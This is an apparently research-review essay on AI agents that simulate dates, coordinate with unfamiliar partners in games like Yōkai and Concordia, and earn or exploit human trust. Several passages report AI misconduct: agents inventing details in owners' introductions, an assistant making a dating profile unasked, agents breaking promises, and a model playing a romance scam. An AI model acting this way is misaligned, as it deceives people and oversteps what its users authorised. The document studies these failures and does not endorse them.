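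Yue and colleagues also did not try a simple statistical formula on the questionnaires, although such a formula did better than the observer on Shang and colleagues' divorce data. They acknowledge that their data came from research on substance use and contain little information about some aspects of romance. The couples also began at different stages, and knowing which couples were already married might predict a good deal without any simulation.

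### What profiles have failed to predict

Psychologists have tried for decades to predict attraction from profiles, and their results give reason to doubt that profiles contain the information needed. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) applied machine learning to more than 100 traits and preferences that 350 people had reported before speed dating. They split each person's desire for a date into three parts.

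Suppose the average rating at an event is 5. Anna tends to like people, and the ratings she gives average 1 point higher. Ben is popular, and the ratings he receives average 1.5 points higher. We would therefore expect Anna to rate Ben 7.5, but she rates him 9. The extra 1.5 points are her desire for Ben in particular, which is what a matchmaker needs to know.

Joel and colleagues could predict between 4 and 18 per cent of the variation in how much people liked others in general, and between 7 and 27 per cent of the variation in how much others liked them. They could not predict any of the variation in how much one person liked another in particular, beyond these two general tendencies.

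Simulated speed dates can therefore predict matches without measuring compatibility. If Ben is popular and Anna is easy to please, their date is more likely than average to end in a match, and a score that reflects those two facts will have an AUC above 0.5. Shang and colleagues do not separate the three parts. They could do so by simulating each person with many partners, subtracting each person's average score, and testing whether what remains predicts matches.

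Predictions improve once people have a relationship to describe. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality across 43 longitudinal couples studies* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) used data on 11,196 couples from 29 laboratories. People's judgements of their relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was and how appreciative they felt, predicted up to 45 per cent of the variation in its quality at the time. Individual traits such as life satisfaction or attachment anxiety predicted up to 21 per cent. For relationship quality at the end of the studies, the figures were lower, at up to 18 and 12 per cent.

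The partner's answers added little to a person's own, and no set of measures predicted well whose relationship would improve or worsen. The first finding helps explain why the divorce survey works so well, since most of its questions are about the relationship. The second casts doubt on RELATE-Sim's attempt to forecast change from questionnaires completed at the start, although marrying or breaking up is not the same as a change in relationship quality.

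Similarity also predicts little about how satisfied couples are. In a study of more than 20,000 married people in Australia, Britain and Germany, Dyrenforth, Kashy and colleagues (2010) found that similar personalities explained less than half a per cent of the variation in relationship satisfaction. Each partner's own personality explained more. Shang and colleagues prompt their observer to give points for shared interests and values, which may therefore be the wrong things to reward.

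People's accounts of what they want are unreliable too. Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex differences in mate preferences revisited*, asked speed daters beforehand how much they valued looks and earning prospects. Men said they cared more about looks and women about earning prospects, but these stated preferences did not predict whom they went on to like. A persona agent that follows its owner's stated preferences may therefore choose differently from its owner.

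### Whether simulated talk adds information

Shang and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues, reply that profiles are the wrong basis for judging compatibility because it emerges from how two people interact. They say a list of traits cannot show how a couple recovers from an argument.

Research on real conversations gives this reply some support. Psychologists had ChatGPT read transcripts of 964 real speed dates and predict how they went. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the outcomes, but it was about as good as human readers at telling which pairs would exchange contact details. Its predictions also added some information to the daters' own. So what people say to each other carries some information about how a date went, and a language model can pick up part of it.

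The transcript of a real date can reveal something new about Anna and Ben, such as Anna laughing at a joke when no questionnaire could have predicted it. In a simulated date, everything specific to the two of them comes from their profiles, and the model adds only general knowledge of how people behave and some randomness. If the profiles contain no trace of what would draw Anna to Ben, simulating more conversation cannot recover it.

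Simulation may still be useful, because a profile may contain information that ordinary statistics miss. For example, one partner may avoid conflict while the other needs to settle every argument before bed. A formula trained on a few hundred people could easily fail to learn how those two traits interact, but a language model may have learned in training that such couples struggle to resolve arguments. Simulating an argument between them could make use of that knowledge in the prediction. Joel and colleagues' failure in 2017 does not rule this out, because their method had to learn every such combination from 350 people.

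To test the idea, researchers would have the same model judge the same descriptions with and without a simulation, with equal numbers of attempts. They would also check whether the simulation predicts desire for one particular person. Yue and colleagues did the first part, but with unequal numbers of attempts, and neither group did the second.

Researchers could also, as Yue and colleagues propose, show participants the three or four options in a scene and compare their choices with those of the agents playing them. This would directly estimate how far the simulated behaviour is from human behaviour, at least as people report it. Shang and colleagues' theorem depends on that distance.

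### Agents that meet before their owners

Developers are already building matchmakers on this principle. One prototype, Pixel Societies, debuted at a hackathon at University College London. According to TechDefused's *Pixel Societies*, it gives users pixel-art agents that imitate them, walk around a virtual campus and talk to one another. The conversations produce signals about how compatible the users are.

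Wired covered this kind of tool in "AI Agents Are Coming for Your Dating Life", which *Can AI improve your dating life?* (Hindi, 2026) describes as a report on agents that look for compatible friends, colleagues and partners for their users. Nicole Ellison, who studies online dating at the University of Michigan, told Wired that online dating is a form of labour and that she understands why people want to outsource it. That explains the demand for such agents but doesn't show that they choose well. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Pixel Societies' signals predict how two people get on when they meet.

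A larger trial took place in June 2026 in a temporary community in California, where 239 residents each had an agent for four weeks. According to Huxiu, an agent looked for people who suited its owner's profile and needs, exchanged information with those people's agents and discussed whether an introduction made sense. If both agents agreed, they suggested it to their owners, who decided for themselves. One resident who needed help with design approached another and said his agent had told him to come and talk.

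The agents found 9,688 possible connections and recommended 572 meetings. Both people accepted in 147 cases, about a quarter of the recommendations. About 35 of the residents' requests concerned dating, and these produced about 670 possible matches. One resident wanted someone single who read philosophy of mind, went climbing at weekends and was seriously thinking about starting a family.

An accepted introduction shows only that two people were willing to talk, which is much weaker than showing that they liked each other. The 147 acceptances also mix dating with requests for design help and other practical matters. No residents were introduced at random for comparison, so it is unclear how much the agents' discussions improved on chance. People who have just moved into a temporary community may accept a quarter of their introductions even when the matches are random.

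Each agent in the trial's community had to rely on what another person's agent told it, and Huxiu reports that some agents invented information in their owners' introductions. Shang and colleagues' couples don't have this problem, because one research team wrote both partners' descriptions. On MoltMatch, a dating site for agents that attracted attention in February 2026, the owner may not even know that a profile exists. The News International's *Agentic AI dating era* describes the case of Jack Luo, a Californian who had signed up for a general-purpose assistant, which made him a dating profile without being told to. He said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

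## Partners the agent was not trained with

An agent that looks for partners on its owner's behalf will have to deal with agents it has never met. But researchers tested most of the learning agents described so far only with the partners they had trained with.

Suppose that in separate training runs for Fog of Love, one pair learns to always pick option 1, another option 2 and another option 3. Every pair matches in all 100 scenes. In cross-play, researchers swap partners between the pairs, and the new partners match only if they have the same habit. If the three habits are equally common, the swapped pairs match in about a third of scenes on average, no more often than agents that choose at random. The different-option pairs in Fog of Love met fewer of their goals than the same-option pairs, which gives some idea of how much these mismatches would hurt the agents' results.

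Researchers call the test with the original partner self-play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that agents trained in self-play often end up with arbitrary conventions that are useless to outsiders. Zero-shot coordination research looks for training methods that avoid such conventions. Developers agree on a method, but each runs it separately, without agreeing on the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a training run). Their agents first meet in the test. A good method produces agents that score almost as well with each other as with their training partners.

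*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes cross-play as an easy way to estimate whether a method might work with people. Cross-play needs no human participants, but two agents trained with the same method are probably more alike than an agent and a person.

### Reading a partner's moves in Yōkai

In Yōkai, a cooperative card game, players try to sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, turned it into a test of cross-play. Their main version has two players, nine cards in three colours and four hint cards. A turn goes as follows:

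1. The player looks privately at two cards.
2. The player moves one card, keeping all the cards connected.
3. The player either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint shows one or more colours, and it may be misleading.

A player can end the game instead of taking a turn, and the pair wins if each colour forms one group. Winners get 5 points for every hint card still face down, 2 for every hint turned over but not placed, and 1 for every correct hint. They lose 1 for every wrong hint. A pair that uses all four hints correctly takes eight turns and scores 4. A pair that stops after six turns, with three correct hints placed and one still face down, scores 8. But the pair loses if a player ends the game before the colours are grouped.

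To stop early, players have to use their partner's actions to learn about cards they have not seen. Suppose Mia has looked at card 1 and knows that it is blue. Tom looks at cards 1 and 2, then moves card 1 next to card 2. Mia can infer that card 2 is also blue. If Tom remembers that she has looked at card 1, he can expect her to work this out.

Mia's inference is sound only if Tom moves cards for the reason she assumes. Two agents that train together could instead learn to gather blue cards in the top left corner, so that moving a card there means "blue". An agent from another training run might have learned to gather red cards there and so misread the move.

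Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared plain self-play with three methods meant to prevent such private conventions. High-entropy training encourages agents to keep varying their choices. Other-Play shows each agent a randomly recoloured and rotated version of the board, so the two can't rely on a shared meaning for "blue" or "top left". Off-belief learning has an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a reference policy, which makes private codes harder to develop. The table gives averages over 12 training runs per method.

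| Training method | Score with familiar partner | Score with unfamiliar partner | Games won after ending early, familiar | Games won after ending early, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-belief learning (level with the best cross-play score) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

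Agents trained by plain self-play ended the game early less often with unfamiliar partners, but when they did, they were wrong half the time. So they became more cautious but also misjudged what they knew. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found further evidence of this misjudgement inside the networks, where the cards' colours were harder to read off when the partner was unfamiliar.

The conventions that lowered scores with strangers seem to have been mainly about where cards go. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues used a variant of Other-Play that varied only the colours, agents scored 7.6 with familiar partners and 2.1 with strangers. When they varied only the rotation, the score with strangers was 4.8, as high as when they varied both.

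Five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7, and they won every game they ended early. The agents had an advantage, because the program kept showing them the colours of cards they had already seen. With so few players, this is only a rough comparison.

Before Yōkai, most researchers in the field used Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. In 2020, Other-Play agents scored 24.06 with familiar partners and 22.07 with unfamiliar ones. The best recent method scores 24.48 and 24.47, so there is almost no gap left to close. Hanabi also makes coordination easier in some ways, since hints are always true, cards stay in fixed places and nobody has to decide when to stop. Of the three methods compared, high-entropy training does best in Hanabi and Other-Play does worst, but Other-Play does best in two-player Yōkai, so choosing a method from Hanabi results alone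 would have meant choosing the wrong one for that game.

Yōkai has limits as a test. In the three-player game, agents trained by plain self-play score 7.8 with familiar partners but only 0.2 with unfamiliar ones. With four players, or with 16 cards, agents fail even with the partners they trained with, so those versions cannot yet show whether unfamiliar partners cause the failure. The unfamiliar partners also all came from the same code, run with different random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether methods hold up when implementation details differ too.

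An obvious way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train it with many different ones. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, tried this in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They produced the most varied set of training partners, but variety mattered less than whether the partners helped the agent learn to work out what others were thinking.

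### Language models among strangers: the Concordia contest

Language models have learned many human conventions from text, so they might cope better with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested this in games where players' interests only partly overlap. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all of which ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the programs around the model that handled memory, calculations and prompts. Another program, the game master, described each situation in words and determined the results of the agents' actions.

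There were five settings. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, Reality Show, contestants played a series of small games that drew on the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, and they could talk before each decision. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. In the stag hunt, both do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe.

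A promise to cooperate deserves more trust in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects the other to cooperate also wants to cooperate in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma they would gain by breaking the promise, unless a bad reputation hurt them in later games.

The organisers introduced unfamiliar partners in two ways. In "resident" tests, copies of the submitted agent outnumbered characters written by the organisers, which tested whether the agent could keep cooperating when outsiders were present. In "visitor" tests, the agent joined a majority of the organisers' characters and had to adapt to their behaviour. Some characters were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. Teams practised on public scenarios for two months, but the final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the organisers had held back. The five best agents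 and a baseline agent then played one another.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest possible score in a scenario. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline. Before the contest, Smith and colleagues had labelled the settings with the abilities they thought each required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled as requiring them to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour.

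Reality Show required three of these abilities: persuasion, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. It was the only setting labelled for following conventions, while the other labels pool several settings, so the result for that label is probably the closest to a result for Reality Show itself. Across the contest, agents lost track of their goals, made selfish choices or didn't do what they had just said they would do, a failure that is especially damaging in a game that depends on promises.

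The final shows how much an agent's standing depends on its partners. An agent called MegaMind, which picked an "expert" personality to counter its opponents, led the main evaluation with a rating of 1588, against the baseline's 1477. Among the six finalists, its rating fell to 1433, which put it in last place, below the baseline's 1459. Other ranking methods placed it fourth. The winner, which had placed fourth in the main evaluation, looked for common ground between the other agents while also considering its own profit.

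These scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, since Gemma 2 was a small model even then. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, perhaps because the teams had fitted them too closely to those scenarios. The finalists were also only partly unfamiliar to one another, because they all ran on the same model. A language model assigned the scores, so a high score partly depends on that model's interpretation of events.

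### When the stranger is a person

When agents play with people, it is important to separate three claims: that the agent plays well, that it predicts what people would do, and that it serves people well. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that one of the first two can be true without the other. In each round, one partner described an abstract figure made of geometric shapes, and the other had to pick it out from ten figures. They swapped roles each round and saw each figure five times in 50 rounds. The model was GPT-5 with little reasoning before each answer.

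| Pair | Correct in first ten rounds | Correct by the end | Words per description by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |

Human pairs and GPT-5 pairs both developed conventions that worked. People compared the figures to things such as an ice skater and soon needed only a few words. GPT-5 mostly kept describing the shapes in detail. In mixed pairs, people often suggested a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

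Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and shorten its descriptions over time. Mixed pairs became as brief as human pairs and somewhat more accurate than before. They still did worse than human pairs, even though participants now took GPT-5 for a person 59 per cent of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing.

### Choosing between people and bots

In the figure game, participants had to work with whoever they got. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, let people choose. They ran three experiments with 975 participants in total, using a version of the trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand money to another who may or may not share the proceeds. Each round had a "selector" and two "candidates":

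1. The selector starts with 10 points and sends both candidates the same question. Each candidate replies, and all three players see the replies.
2. The selector invests the 10 points in one candidate or keeps them. An investment triples to 30 points.
3. Each candidate decides how many of the 30 points to return if selected, without knowing the selector's choice.
4. The selector says how much they expect each candidate to return, and then everyone sees the decisions.

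Most groups had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The program reshuffled players every round and kept them anonymous, so nobody could build a reputation or stay with a good partner. Selectors could learn only which kind of candidate tended to be generous. The bots knew the rules but received no advice on strategy and could not learn between rounds.

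*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues) describes the first two experiments more fully. The first, with 375 participants, hid who was a bot. The second, with 300, compared hiding this with showing it with an icon beside each candidate.

| Condition | Average return from bots | Average return from people | Share of investments that went to bots |
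|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, first experiment | 19.1 | 11.4 | 47% |
| Hidden, second experiment | 18.9 | 11.0 | 50% |
| Disclosed, second experiment | 19.2 | 12.2 | 41% in the first two rounds, 58% in the last five |

When the bots' identity was hidden, selectors showed no preference for them, although bots returned far more than people did. Bots were also easy to recognise because their messages averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that offered one. Even in the second half of the first experiment, selectors picked one in only 63 per cent of those rounds, about the same as choosing at random.

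Selectors credited people with the hidden bots' generosity, rather than simply disliking bots, and this made the less generous people look better. By the last round of the first experiment, selectors expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who actually returned 9.7. Over the whole experiment, they expected about 13.7 from bots, much less than the bots returned.

Disclosure at first reduced the bots' share of investments and later increased it. The shift was larger than it appears in the table, because selectors often had no choice between a person and a bot. With random pairing, both candidates are bots in two rounds out of nine and both are people in another two, so even a selector who always preferred bots could give them only 78 per cent of investments. If selectors invested equally often in every kind of round, bots won about a third of the direct contests with people at first and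 nearly two-thirds later.

Selectors also did better when they knew the candidates' identities. In the second experiment, they fell an average of 2.7 points per round short of the best possible payoff, compared with 3.9 when identities were hidden. The third experiment, with twice as many rounds, broadly confirmed the pattern. Human candidates hardly changed their behaviour, even though they were losing investments to bots.

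Selectors in this game did well with bots, at least in points. But the points were worth nothing to the bots, and an operator with something to gain could run a bot that kept more of them. Because selectors judge bots as a group, such a bot could benefit for a while from the trust that generous bots had earned.

### How far the preference holds

The second experiment repeated the hidden-identity result, but the same team ran it, using the same game. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Studies of related games support parts of the finding.

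In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), 3,552 participants played economic games. They were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decision, but not when they were unsure who was deciding. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when their partner was labeled human. Both results fit the bots' poor start after disclosure.

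Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found a similar change with experience. Participants in a repeated trust game trusted AI and human partners equally at first, then invested more in the AI and were more willing to keep investing in it after a loss. In a model fitted to their choices, the learning rate for bad results was lower with AI partners, so each disappointment changed participants' expectations less. This helps when a reliable partner makes an occasional mistake, but it would also make people slower to stop investing in an AI that had started to exploit them.

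*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) shows the danger more directly. For a week, 22 people chatted with a human operator and a language model, both following instructions based on a romance scam. The model played its role well enough that participants trusted it more than the human, and a scammer would need that trust. The researchers then tested whether participants would install an app that their partner suggested. When participants learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 could say which.

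In all these experiments, people decided whether to trust an AI. Language models chose whom to approach in the 2026 matching markets of Hoshino and colleagues, but agents could not betray their partners after the match. Having a language model choose the partner in a trust experiment would test whether it can learn which candidates keep their promises.

### Can language models stand in for participants?

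If language models behaved like people in these games, researchers could test many more rules and payoffs than they can afford to with volunteers. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* describes work in which advanced models playing the trust game responded to risk and to the prospect of a return much as people do. It also cautions that the game reduces trust to a few numerical choices, so a model that plays it as people do reproduces only a small part of how they decide whom to trust.

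A model can respond in the right direction and still get the amounts wrong. Jiang and colleagues' bots were persona agents, each with an invented character and style of speech. In groups without bots, people returned 12.3 points on average, so investing earned the selector a profit of 2.3. The bots returned 19.1 on average, which would have made the profit 9.1, about four times as high. The bots also differed much less from one another than people did, with a variance of 11 compared with 42. A simulation built from them would overestimate how safe it is to trust a stranger.

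This test is imperfect because Jiang and colleagues did not ask the bots to imitate particular people or to predict a typical human return. Better instructions might bring the bots' average return closer to the human average. Trying other models might not have revealed the error, since they found that five other leading models behaved much like GPT-4o. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the models that Affonso tested ranged from almost never cooperating to cooperating most of the time, so the choice of model could decide the result.

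Simulated selectors might also be too trusting. Human candidates often promised more than they returned, and human selectors gradually learned to discount their promises. *Propensity to trust* cites research in which language-model agents tended to believe whatever other agents wrote unless prompted to be sceptical.

A stand-in also has to respond as people do when the rules change. Wang and colleagues' players, for example, began to leave defectors only after staying with them had become worse for their own payoffs. A simulation could match how often people cooperate under one set of payoffs and still fail to reproduce that change.

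Jones and colleagues used simulated participants to develop their second prompt for the figure game, which makes the game a practical test of such simulations. They had copies of GPT-5 play each other and adjusted the prompt until the descriptions looked human and grew shorter the way people's do. The simulated pairs were brief and highly accurate. When real people played with the same model and prompt, accuracy was well below that of two people playing together. A developer who had tested only with simulated users would have wrongly expected the model to be a good partner for people.
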